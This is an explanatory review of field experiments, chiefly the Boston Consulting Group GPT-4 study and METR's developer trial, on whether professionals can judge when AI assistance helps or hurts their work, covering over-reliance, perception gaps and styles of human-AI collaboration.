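# Field experiments on whether professionals can tell where AI helps or hurts their work

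## What it means to misjudge AI help, and how an experiment can show it

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report that management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) solved a business case correctly 84.5% of the time without AI. The two groups that had the AI model GPT-4 solved it correctly only 70.6% and 60% of the time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

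In both experiments, skilled people did their own kind of work and did not have to follow the AI. A consultant who could tell that GPT-4's answer was wrong could have discarded it, and a programmer who noticed that the tool was slowing them down could have closed it.

The tools were language-model assistants. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and an assistant uses one to answer a typed request with a plan, an analysis or working computer code. The consultants had a tool much like ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 as of April 2023. The programmers, whose trial the research group METR ran, mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an assistant that can also search a project's files, change them and run commands. They worked in early 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. All these models are now several generations old, and the figures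 describe their effects at the time.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what an AI does well a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. AI assistance improves a worker's results on tasks inside the frontier and worsens them on tasks outside it. The frontier is specific to a given model at a given date.

People can hand over different amounts of their work to an AI. With advice, the AI gives an opinion and the person makes the decision. Psychologists study this with a judge-advisor set-up, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). With assistance, the AI produces part of the work, such as a draft or a block of code, and the person edits it and fits it to the rest. With full delegation, the person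 hands over the whole task and looks at the result. METR (2026) reports that by late 2025 some programmers worked in nearly this way, starting an AI agent on one task and doing something unrelated while it ran.

Under self-directed delegation, workers choose which tasks or parts of tasks to hand to an AI, instead of following a manager's instructions or a rule. The result depends heavily on how well they can judge the tool.

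### Three judgements

Before starting a task, a worker judges whether AI will help with it. When they see the output, they judge whether it is right. Afterwards, they judge whether the AI did help, which is likely to affect whether they use it next time. Any one of these judgements can be wrong when the others are right. For example, an accountant might wrongly expect an AI to handle a tax question, but spot the mistake in its answer at once and lose only five minutes. They might also be right that AI will help with a long letter, but miss the one wrong date in it.

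METR recorded programmers' judgements of AI's effect before and after the work. Each programmer listed the tasks they meant to do and estimated how long each would take without AI and when using AI "to the best of your ability". A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. At the end, they gave a single number in an exit survey: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. The perception gap is the difference between the effect people believe AI had and the measured effect. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but the trial found that it had made them 19% slower, a gap of 39 percentage points.

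BCG's experiment has no such record. In the opening survey, consultants answered seven questions about AI, including how familiar they were with the tools, how often they used ChatGPT and whether AI could in principle automate their job. None of the questions covered where GPT-4 would help and where it would not. Misjudgement therefore has to be inferred from the results. Consultants with the tool, who had good reason to do well, gave more wrong answers than consultants without it. That is decent evidence that the group misjudged something, but it doesn't show what. A consultant who trusted GPT-4 from the start and one who had doubts but found its argument convincing would submit the same wrong recommendation.

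In experiments where doctors diagnose with AI support, the scores of their final diagnoses give similar evidence about how well they judge AI output. An experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, compared business performance, which combines the effects of what the owners chose to ask and which answers they chose to follow.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

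People can misjudge AI output through over-reliance, which means accepting output they should have rejected, or under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring output they should have used. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish both from trust because the two terms describe behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

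The cleanest way to observe either error is to have people answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter, though it uses "incorrect self-reliance" for the outcome labeled under-reliance in the table.

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
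| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Counting both over-reliance and under-reliance matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Telling people to be more sceptical will not help those who already ignore good answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Both rates are low, but over-reliance rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

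Much professional work has no single right answer, so the definitions need a different basis. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) bases them on relative performance. People over-rely when they trust an AI that does worse than they would, and under-rely when they fail to use one that does better, as when a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. This approach suits programming well, because AI code may end up correct and still take longer to check and repair than the programmer would have needed to write it.

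The table cannot be filled in for the BCG consultants. The case they first solved without AI was about sales channels, while the main case was about brands, so no one knows which consultants would have got the main case right unaided. At BCG, too, the researchers infer over-reliance from group results. The studies that do use the two-answer method, however, seldom involve experts. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 drew on novices.

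### Random assignment, with an example

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI tool speeds up its programmers. Comparing tasks done with and without the tool could mislead the company, because programmers choose when to use it. The tool will look slow if they save it for the hardest problems and fast if they use it on trivial ones.

Random assignment removes that choice. Take 200 tasks and flip a coin for each, and suppose that 100 land in the AI-allowed condition, where the programmer may use any AI tool or none, and 100 in the AI-disallowed condition, which serves as the control group. The coin has no connection with how hard a task is, so hard and easy tasks should spread about evenly. Say the AI-allowed tasks take 66 minutes on average and the others 60. The treatment effect, the difference that the condition itself makes, is then estimated by

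$$\frac{66}{60} - 1 = +10\%.$$

METR uses the same ratio to define the change in time taken, but its main estimate also adjusts for how long the programmers expected each task to take.

The groups are only about evenly matched, so luck could account for some of the difference between their average times. If task times in each group have a standard deviation of 30 minutes (a measure of how widely they scatter around the average), that difference has a standard error of √(30²/100 + 30²/100), or about 4.2 minutes. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that distance on either side of the estimate, here from 2 minutes faster to 14 minutes slower, or about −4% to +24%. If the company repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the tool may make no difference, or even help a little. With 400 tasks in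 each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between 2 and 10 minutes slower, which excludes zero.

The intervals in METR's real trials are about this wide. The 19% slowdown had an interval from +2% to +39%, which only just excludes zero. Among the newly recruited programmers in the repeat trial, METR estimated a change of −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%, so that result doesn't settle whether AI made them faster or slower.

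BCG randomised people, while METR randomised tasks. METR's design compares each programmer's AI-allowed tasks with their own AI-disallowed ones, which is how a trial with only 16 people could detect an effect. Its weakness is that the programmers decide which tasks to submit, and randomisation can balance only those. In the repeat trial, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out.

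### Access to AI and use of it

Both experiments assigned people access to AI and let them choose whether to use it. The difference between access and use hardly matters at BCG, because 97.6% of the consultants with access used the tool at least once. It matters somewhat more at METR. In 44 screen recordings of work where AI was allowed, the programmers sent no prompt to an AI model in 16.4% of cases, although most still had AI suggestions appearing as they typed. In 54 recordings of work where AI was not allowed, METR's reviewers found three instances of AI use, at least one of them apparently accidental.

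Becker and colleagues keep these cases and compare the tasks as assigned, so their 19% is the effect of permission to use AI. Dropping the cases would bring back the problem that the coin flip solved, because the programmers chose when not to use AI. The forecasts were of something slightly different, how long the work would take if the programmer did use AI, but this difference looks far too small to account for a gap of 39 points.

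Optional access also lets a slowdown count as evidence of misjudgement. As Becker and colleagues point out, programmers who want to be fast and can see that AI is slowing them down should stop using it, so allowing AI should not slow them down on average. If it does, either they cannot see the slowdown or they want something besides speed, such as easier work. The exit survey helps to separate these explanations, because people who knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier would have reported a slowdown, and on average these programmers reported a speedup.

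### Why not simply ask people?

To answer a survey question about the effect of AI, people must compare their work with what they would have done in the same month without it, which they never observed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. A survey can't check that figure. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been keener to reply. Answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. A speed gain means finishing given tasks faster, while a value gain means producing more worthwhile work in total. A researcher who builds an attractive data dashboard in an hour may have gained a lot of speed but little value. When METR asked the same people about value, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times.

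To measure how far such beliefs differ from the facts, a study has to collect both from the same people. METR knew of only one field experiment on AI and productivity that had done so, its own 2025 trial.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three online studies with 2,691 participants, who did small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions it made them 10 seconds slower. Practice with AI did not correct their beliefs, at least within one session. Participants told to use AI on two tasks chose it more often on the next two than participants who had worked alone (44.5% against 27.7%), and their beliefs about its speed were less accurate.

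A companion experiment with 1,237 people suggests a possible reason. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people predicted their unaided times well but underestimated their times with AI by almost a minute. Those who worked with AI took about as long as those who worked without it but reported less mental effort, and people may mistake work that feels easier for faster work. However, different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so these are differences between group averages. Tasks such as adding two numbers are also very different from professional work.

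A field experiment tests people in their real work, with somewhat less control than in a laboratory. METR's programmers fixed bugs and built features in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. No two tasks were alike, and METR measured how long they took but did not grade the answers. BCG's researchers describe theirs as a "laboratory-in-the-field" experiment. As in a laboratory, every consultant in a given arm got the same invented client and the same documents, so graders could mark a recommendation right or wrong. But the participants were working consultants, senior BCG staff had designed the tasks to resemble their daily work, and performance counted towards their bonuses. The top 20% earned a commendation to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% did not get the credit given to everyone else who made an honest effort.

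## Consultants using GPT-4 at Boston Consulting Group

BCG hires about 1% of applicants and bases promotions largely on strict appraisals. In 2023 the firm invited consultants around the world to take part in a five-hour experiment with AI. Of the 852 who filled in the enrolment survey, 758 finished the experiment. They made up about 7% of BCG's consultants who do client work without managing others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues released the results as a working paper in September 2023. *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026 that covers the same participants but reports a different headline figure for quality.

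The researchers put each consultant in one of two arms. In one, 385 people developed a new shoe, a job the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. In the other, 373 people advised the chief executive of a clothing company on a case the researchers had made hard for GPT-4.

Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person's skill. The shoe arm invented a drink, and the clothing arm chose a sales channel. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The control group worked without AI. The GPT-4 group used a GPT-4 chat tool that recorded every prompt and reply. The overview group used the same tool and got about 30 minutes of training in how to prompt it. Each group had 119 to 130 people, and the researchers balanced the groups for gender, office location, time at BCG, openness to new technology and whether English was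 a first language.

Speed did not count towards the consultants' bonuses. A senior head of office told the researchers that BCG does not consider how long work took when it appraises consultants, as long as they meet the agreed deadline.

### Inside the frontier: developing a shoe

Before the experiment, the researchers checked that simple prompts got useful answers to the shoe questions from GPT-4. The consultants had 90 minutes for 18 subtasks. They proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, picked one, described a prototype, divided the market into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, and outlined a 2,500-word article about the process. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the subtasks covered almost everything the company does between having an idea and launching a product.

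The control group completed 82% of the subtasks, the GPT-4 group 91% and the overview group 93%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report this in the abstract as 12.2% more tasks, which is the average gain of 10 percentage points divided by the control group's 82%.

Participants had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed as the time people took to reach the last question. The control group took 84 minutes on average, the GPT-4 group 61 and the overview group 65. The reductions of 27.6% and 22.5% average to the 25.1% reported in the abstract.

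The effect on quality is less certain. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the 2026 version, the control group averaged 4.4, the GPT-4 group 5.7 and the overview group 5.9, an improvement of about 32% with AI. The 2023 abstract reported an improvement of more than 40%. The consultants' answers were the same in both versions, but the grading was different. In 2023, two graders drawn from BCG staff and business students scored each answer, while in 2026 three business students did. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and later brought in graders with experience of shoe design.

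| Graders | Control group's score | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people per answer (2023 version) | 4.10 | +1.56 (38.0%) | +1.75 (42.5%) |
| Three people per answer (2026 version) | 4.38 | +1.31 (29.9%) | +1.48 (33.9%) |
| GPT-4 (2026 version) | 7.10 | +1.22 (17.1%) | +1.35 (19.0%) |
| Design graders, all 18 subtasks | 4.50 | +1.61 (35.9%) | +1.75 (38.9%) |
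| Design graders, creativity of single shoe ideas | 4.04 | +0.47 (11.7%) | +0.57 (14.0%) |

Between the two versions, the control group's score rose and the gains in points shrank, and both changes lower the percentage gain. The percentage also depends on how generous the graders are. The percentage gains from GPT-4's grading look small mainly because GPT-4 gave the control group high marks. In points, its estimates are close to those of the three human graders.

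A comparison of ranks avoids this problem. The 2026 test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant from the GPT-4 group would outscore a randomly chosen consultant from the control group about 93% of the time, and that one from the overview group would do so about 98% of the time. The effect is very large by either measure.

Business students might be impressed by fluent writing, so the design graders are an important check. They were students of product or industrial design who had worked on footwear. Five of them first rated the shoe ideas one at a time, in random order, without knowing that AI had helped with any. The researchers told them to ignore grammar and spelling. Three of the five then graded the answers to all 18 questions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues regard the agreement between the different groups as strong evidence that AI-written text did not fool the graders.

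The design graders show that the result doesn't depend on using business students as graders. But the gain was less than half as large when they rated single ideas for creativity, where presentation matters least. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fuller and more fluent answers, which clients also pay for. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the design graders judged creativity from a designer's point of view and did not assess whether an idea would make business sense.

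#### Who gained, and what they kept

The weaker consultants gained the most from AI. In the working paper, consultants who placed in the lower half on the drinks task scored 43% higher on the shoe task with AI, and those in the upper half scored 17% higher. The revised figures are 31% and 11%, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

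These figures compare people's scores with their own earlier scores, so they probably exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap between the lower and upper halves. People who scored in the lower half partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, with or without AI. People who scored in the upper half partly through good luck will tend to do worse, but the upper half still improved overall.

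Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) report in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's own account of the experiment, that consultants' answers tended to be worse the more they departed from GPT-4's draft. Each 10% of extra divergence went with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. They conclude that people mistrust the technology where it could help them most.

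The working paper explains how the researchers measured copying. For each answer, they found the most similar reply that GPT-4 had given that consultant and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{retainment} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and an answer with every character changed scores 0. The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by pasting in a reply and changing a few words.

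The working paper interprets this much more cautiously than BCG's article does. A consultant with a high score might have pasted in the first reply without thinking, or might have spent twenty minutes improving the prompts and then copied an excellent reply. Consultants also chose how much to keep, so random assignment can't show the effect of keeping more.

Another problem is that the scores in this analysis probably came from GPT-4, which may favour text like its own. On the working paper's fitted line, even a consultant who kept none of GPT-4's wording would score about 7.6. The human graders gave the AI groups less than 6 on average, while GPT-4 gave them about 8.5. The evidence for under-reliance on the shoe task is therefore fairly weak.

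GPT-4 also made the consultants' ideas more alike. Candelon and colleagues put the loss of diversity at 41%. The researchers measured similarity by converting each shoe idea into numbers that represent its meaning and comparing it with other people's ideas. The most similar ideas came from 100 ChatGPT sessions that the researchers ran without consultants. Individual consultants could not have noticed the similarity, because each saw only their own list, which GPT-4 had improved.

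### Outside the frontier: choosing a clothing brand

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) wanted a second task that good consultants could solve but GPT-4 could not, at least from a simple prompt. They wrote that GPT-4's capabilities made such a task difficult to design, and they went through several versions.

The researchers based the task on an existing business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. The client was an invented company called Kleding with three brands, for men, women and children. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial data by brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. The consultants had up to 60 minutes to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words that picked one brand to invest in for revenue growth, justified the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

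The researchers then adjusted the documents so that the spreadsheet looked complete and a reader could reach a plausible recommendation from the numbers alone. But the interviews contained details that changed how the numbers should be interpreted, and anyone who combined the two would recommend a different brand. When the researchers tested the case in advance, GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even with the instructions, the data and the interviews.

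As an invented example of this kind of case, suppose that sales of children's clothes grew fastest, but a manager mentions in an interview that most of the growth came from a school-uniform contract that ends this year. Both facts are easy to understand, but people who work only from the spreadsheet will recommend the children's brand and won't be able to discover their mistake from the data in it.

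Candelon and colleagues write that consultants could solve the case with their own judgement or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through better. The case was "outside the frontier" in the sense that the obvious way of using GPT-4 failed.

| | Control group | GPT-4 group | Overview group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 109 (84.5%) | 84 (70.6%) | 75 (60.0%) |
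| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

BCG consultants marked the recommendations right or wrong, and GPT-4's marks agreed with theirs in more than 97% of cases.

#### The arithmetic behind the headline

Together, the two groups with AI got 159 of 244 cases right, or 65.2%. The fall is

$$84.5\% - 65.2\% = 19.3 \text{ percentage points}, \qquad \frac{19.3}{84.5} \approx 23\%.$$

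The share of incorrect solutions more than doubled, from 15.5% without AI to 34.8% with it. Correct solutions therefore fell from 84.5% to 65.2%, a drop of 19 percentage points, or 23%. The 2023 abstract and the discussion section of the 2026 article correctly give the drop in percentage points, and BCG's article gives the relative figure. In the 2026 abstract, consultants with AI are "19% less likely" to produce a correct solution, which read literally would mean a fall to about 68%.

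The 95% confidence interval for the fall, calculated from the counts in the table, is about 11 to 28 percentage points. So chance is a poor explanation for the fall, although the size of the fall is uncertain.

The same numbers limit how many people GPT-4 could have misled. Because assignment was random, about 84.5% of the consultants with AI would have chosen the right brand without it. Let *m* be the share of those people who got the case wrong because of the tool, and let *r* be the share of the others who got it right because of the tool. Then

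$$0.652 = 0.845\,(1 - m) + 0.155\,r.$$

If GPT-4 helped none of the consultants who would have failed alone, *r* is 0 and *m* is about 23%. If it helped all of them reach the right answer, *r* is 1 and *m* is about 41%. Leaving chance variation aside, access to GPT-4 therefore caused between about a quarter and two-fifths of the consultants who could have solved the case alone to get it wrong. That is a lot of over-reliance, though most of these consultants still solved the case with GPT-4 available.

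Being skilled at this sort of case only partly protected consultants from doing worse with GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues report that those who had done best on the baseline task still performed 17% worse when they used it.

#### Faster, and better written

The GPT-4 group spent 18% less time on the case than the control group, and the overview group spent 30% less. Consultants could submit early, and on average both groups with AI left about half of their hour unused, so they had time to check the answer against the interviews. The timings do not show how much checking they did, because GPT-4 also saves time on writing the note, which is separate from picking the brand.

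GPT-4 improved the notes whether they recommended the right brand or the wrong one. BCG consultants and business students graded them for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence without knowing which brand was right. GPT-4 raised the score by 18%, or by 25% for consultants who also got the overview. In the control group, wrong notes averaged 5.3 and correct notes 6.0. Adjusted for differences between the consultants, wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than the control group's wrong notes. That puts them around 7, above the average for the control group's correct notes.

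That last comparison is rough because only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, and they differ from the consultants who chose wrongly with GPT-4, many of whom would have been right alone. Still, a manager who judged these notes by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a right one written without it.

The consultants may have had the same trouble with GPT-4's replies. In informal conversations, many told the researchers that its rationale was very convincing. Candelon and colleagues warn that the model wrote its reasons after its recommendation, so the recommendation did not rest on them. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes further evidence from the chat records on how people handled these replies, including 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's output.

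### What the prompting overview did

The overview was at least partly a test of whether people do better when they know what a tool is bad at. It consisted of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4, a worked example, and a chance to practise on the baseline task that the consultant had just finished. According to Candelon and colleagues, in the clothing arm it also included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying heavily on it for problems of this kind.

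With that warning, 60% of consultants chose the right brand. This was 24.5 percentage points below the control group (95% interval roughly 14 to 35 points), so the warning did not prevent the harm.

It is less certain whether the overview made things worse. The overview group did 10.6 points worse than the GPT-4 group, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 point better to 22 points worse. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 8% of experiments. Candelon and colleagues call the overview group's results "considerably worse" and suggest that training made people overconfident. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure confidence in a way that could confirm it.

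On the shoe task, the overview raised the quality score slightly, by 0.18 points in the 2026 version, and chance is a less likely explanation for this result (a probability of 1.4%).

Copying could explain both results. In the shoe arm, consultants who received the overview kept more of GPT-4's text in their answers. If the overview had the same effect in the clothing arm, it would have improved work where GPT-4's draft was good and damaged it where the draft was wrong. But the working paper reports its copying measure only for the shoe arm, so this explanation is a guess.

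The effect of the warning alone is also unknown, because the same half-hour session taught consultants to use GPT-4 more effectively as well as not to trust it too much, and the practice may well have left the stronger impression. Consultants were warned in general terms that GPT-4 can fail at business problems, but were not told to compare its answer with the interviews. A company repeating the experiment could give one group only the warning and another a specific check to carry out.

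### Where the jagged frontier comes from

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in the 2023 working paper. The phrase is often associated with Ethan Mollick, a management professor and one of the authors, but he shares the credit with his co-authors in an interview with Sana Labs. The term spread quickly. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has spoken of "artificial jagged intelligence", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has advised people to watch for the jagged edges.

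The paper gives three reasons why workers find the frontier hard to see. Language models have abilities that their developers did not deliberately build in, so no manual lists them. The models are immediately useful in expert work, so people start relying on them before they know much about them. Their mistakes also often look plausible. A model in 2023 could produce good product ideas and then fail at basic arithmetic, which is roughly the reverse of what people expect from a computer.

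In the 2023 version, a task was outside the frontier if it was beyond the AI's current capability. The 2026 version instead uses whether AI assistance makes people's work better or worse. The newer definition is easier to measure, but it depends on the users as well as the model. If every consultant had discarded GPT-4's recommendation, accuracy would have stayed near 84.5%, and the clothing case would not count as outside the frontier under the 2026 definition. A task can therefore move inside the frontier because the model improves or because people get better at catching its mistakes.

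The idea has two parts, that AI's effect differs sharply between tasks and that people can't easily tell where it helps and where it hurts. Comparing the shoe arm with the clothing arm gives only weak evidence for the first part, because different people did the two tasks, and graders scored one for quality and marked the other right or wrong. The claim that the tasks were equally hard rests on their designers' judgement.

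The clothing arm provides better evidence because GPT-4 both helped and hurt within a single assignment. Consultants using GPT-4 picked the wrong brand more often than those without it, but they wrote better notes. Someone who concluded from the writing that GPT-4 was good at the whole assignment would have been wrong about the analysis.

### How far one case can take the argument

The experiment had only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. They had also tested the shoe questions to make sure that GPT-4 did well on them, so neither figure describes an average task. A consulting firm that gave its staff GPT-4 for all their work in 2023 could not have predicted from the experiment whether overall quality would rise or fall. That depends on how common cases like Kleding are in real work, and the difficulty of constructing one is weak evidence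 that they were not the majority.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that using a single task is an inherent limitation, but reply that one hard problem beyond the AI's abilities can do disproportionate damage if people rely too heavily on its output. This is a fair point about consequences, since a client who invests in the wrong brand gains little from a better slogan, but it doesn't address how often such problems arise.

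Choosing a task that GPT-4 gets wrong is less of a problem for testing whether consultants notice its mistakes, since that test requires wrong answers. The choice does matter if this mistake was unusually hard to spot. The spreadsheet was designed to look complete, and fewer people might have missed a more obvious error. But 84.5% of the control group found the right brand from the same documents, so most consultants could find the clue.

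The researchers registered the experiment's design, conditions, outcome measures and main analyses in advance, but the registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The frontier is therefore the researchers' interpretation rather than a prediction that the experiment confirmed. The effects of access to AI within each arm do not depend on that interpretation, because they come from random assignment. They barely change after adjusting for differences between consultants, and they remain statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes at once.

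The participants were volunteers near the start of their careers, with up to four years of work experience on average. About half had been at BCG for a year or less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that results might differ for more experienced managers. Across all three groups in the clothing arm, consultants in their first year were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand. Experience therefore helped with the case, but this figure doesn't show whether it also protects people from a wrong AI answer, which matters more for a senior consultant.

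Incentives may also limit how far the findings apply. The researchers expect different effects in jobs that reward speed, such as call centres. They also say that consultants were strongly encouraged to use AI, so some may have used it because they assumed BCG wanted to see what they could do with it, not because they judged it worth using. The consultants still had reason to avoid wrong answers, which could only hurt their standing.

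Given these limits, the clothing arm shows that access to a capable AI can make trained people worse at work they can do alone, even when they have time to check and a reason to be right, and that half an hour of instruction with a warning doesn't reliably prevent this. It doesn't establish how often this happens or whether a warning by itself backfires. The shoe arm supports a large improvement in graded quality, though the size depends on the graders. It provides much weaker evidence on whether people should have edited GPT-4's drafts less.

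GPT-4's age affects the study's numbers more than its reasoning. Current models would probably do better on a case like Kleding. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that people may need to keep updating their sense of where the frontier lies.

In July 2024, Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and to try them again whenever a model changes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his blog. The list would help with tasks where the failure is obvious, such as Mollick's example of writing a satisfying mystery. It would have been less useful to the consultants who recommended the wrong brand, because they would first have had to notice that GPT-4 had failed.

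## How the consultants divided the work and checked the answers

Some consultants on the clothing case questioned GPT-4's answer. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral candidate at Warwick Business School, and several of the original researchers later used the chat tool's records to write two papers. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025) covers how the consultants divided the work with GPT-4, and *GenAI as a Power Persuader* covers what happened when they challenged it.

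### Centaurs and cyborgs

In a 2023 working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the terms "centaur" and "cyborg" for people who work with AI in two different ways. A centaur splits a job into parts and gives the AI only the parts it does well. A cyborg works with the AI within each part. I'd Rather Be Writing, a blog on technical writing, quotes the paper's example of a cyborg who starts a sentence and lets the AI complete it. Mollick later spread the terms through his book *Co-Intelligence*.

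When writing a market report, a centaur might calculate the sales forecast in a spreadsheet and ask the AI only to tidy the summary. A cyborg would do both with the AI, correcting it along the way. The centaur has to judge in advance what the AI does well, while the cyborg can start without knowing this but has to recognise mistakes as they appear.

Randazzo and colleagues added a third group, self-automators, who hand over nearly the whole job. They also defined the groups by two questions: who selects what needs to be done, and who works out how to do it (as worded by Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026, in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*). This made the definition of a centaur stricter. In 2023 a centaur could leave a whole subtask to the AI, but in the later study a centaur also keeps control of the method and uses the AI for support.

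The study covered all 244 consultants in the clothing arm who had GPT-4. The researchers read time-stamped records of nearly 5,000 interactions and interviewed consultants afterwards.

| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who chose what to do | Consultant | Consultant | Left to GPT-4 |
| Who chose how to do it | Largely left to GPT-4 | Consultant | Left to GPT-4 |
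| Accuracy of the recommendation | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the note | About equal to centaurs | About equal to cyborgs | Lowest |

The cyborgs used GPT-4 at every stage. They gave it a role to play, broke the case into steps, added data and had it redo the analysis, and objected when its output conflicted with their own view.

Centaurs asked narrower questions. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then used the formula in Excel. Others asked for background on the industry or had GPT-4 polish text they had written. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that some centaurs told interviewers they were trying not to become too reliant on AI. Some also felt uneasy about taking credit for work AI had produced.

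Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt and finished in one or two exchanges. The institute reports that 44% of them submitted GPT-4's text unchanged and the others made only superficial edits. That 44% is about 29 people, or one in eight of all the consultants with GPT-4.

No consultants let GPT-4 choose the work and then did it themselves. Candelon and colleagues conclude that people who give up control over what to do also tend to give up control over how to do it. The format of the case may also explain this pattern, since a consultant with an hour and a fixed brief has little reason to ask a chatbot for a to-do list and then work through it alone.

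### How much the centaurs' accuracy proves

Walsh and the institute rank the groups by accuracy but don't give percentages. The totals from the main experiment put some limits on them. Of the 244 consultants, 159 chose the right brand, and about 34 were centaurs. Even if every centaur was right, the other 210 or so got

$$\frac{159 - 34}{210} \approx 60\%.$$

Centaurs did best, so cyborgs and self-automators together cannot have scored above the overall average of 65%. Their combined score was between 60% and 65%, compared with 84.5% for consultants without AI. These totals do not show how the errors were split between the two groups.

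The centaurs' lead is uncertain because there were only about 34 of them, compared with about 210 others. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 17 percentage points.

One would also expect the centaurs to lead, because they are defined as the consultants who did the analysis themselves. On the part of the case that decided the answer, they therefore worked much as the control group did. On a task where GPT-4's analysis was better than theirs, the same habit could have made them less accurate.

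A more serious problem is that the consultants chose how to work. The experiment randomly assigned access to GPT-4, but not the way consultants used it. Good analysts may have become centaurs because they could already see the answer, in which case they would have done well however they used the tool. A consultant's approach could also depend on how the case was going. Someone who spotted the clue in the interviews would have a reason to challenge GPT-4's answer, while someone who had run out of ideas would have a reason to paste in everything and rely on the output.

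Candelon and colleagues write that the participants had the same tools and task and weren't given different instructions about how to work with AI, but 125 of the 244 had also been trained with the prompting overview. Those 125 were less accurate than the rest. If the training made people more likely to work as cyborgs or self-automators, it would account for part of the difference in accuracy between the working styles. The researchers assigned the training at random, so comparing how common each style was in the two groups would show whether the training changed how people worked.

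Chat records are a limited basis for sorting people because they contain what a consultant typed but little of what they read or worked out elsewhere. Someone who studied the interviews for twenty minutes and then sent one long prompt could look like a self-automator, although the follow-up interviews may have caught some of these cases. One case also can't show that people have a fixed style. I'd Rather Be Writing reports that its author usually works as a cyborg but has stopped using AI to sort bug reports or plan goals. On EdTech (2026), a newsletter on education technology, reasonably treats the groups as useful archetypes drawn from a narrow sample, with no rigid boundaries between them.

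Candelon and colleagues report that centaurs deepened their business expertise, cyborgs learned to work with AI, and self-automators did neither. A single case of up to an hour can't establish a lasting change in anyone's expertise, though the pattern is plausible because people rarely learn much from work they don't do.

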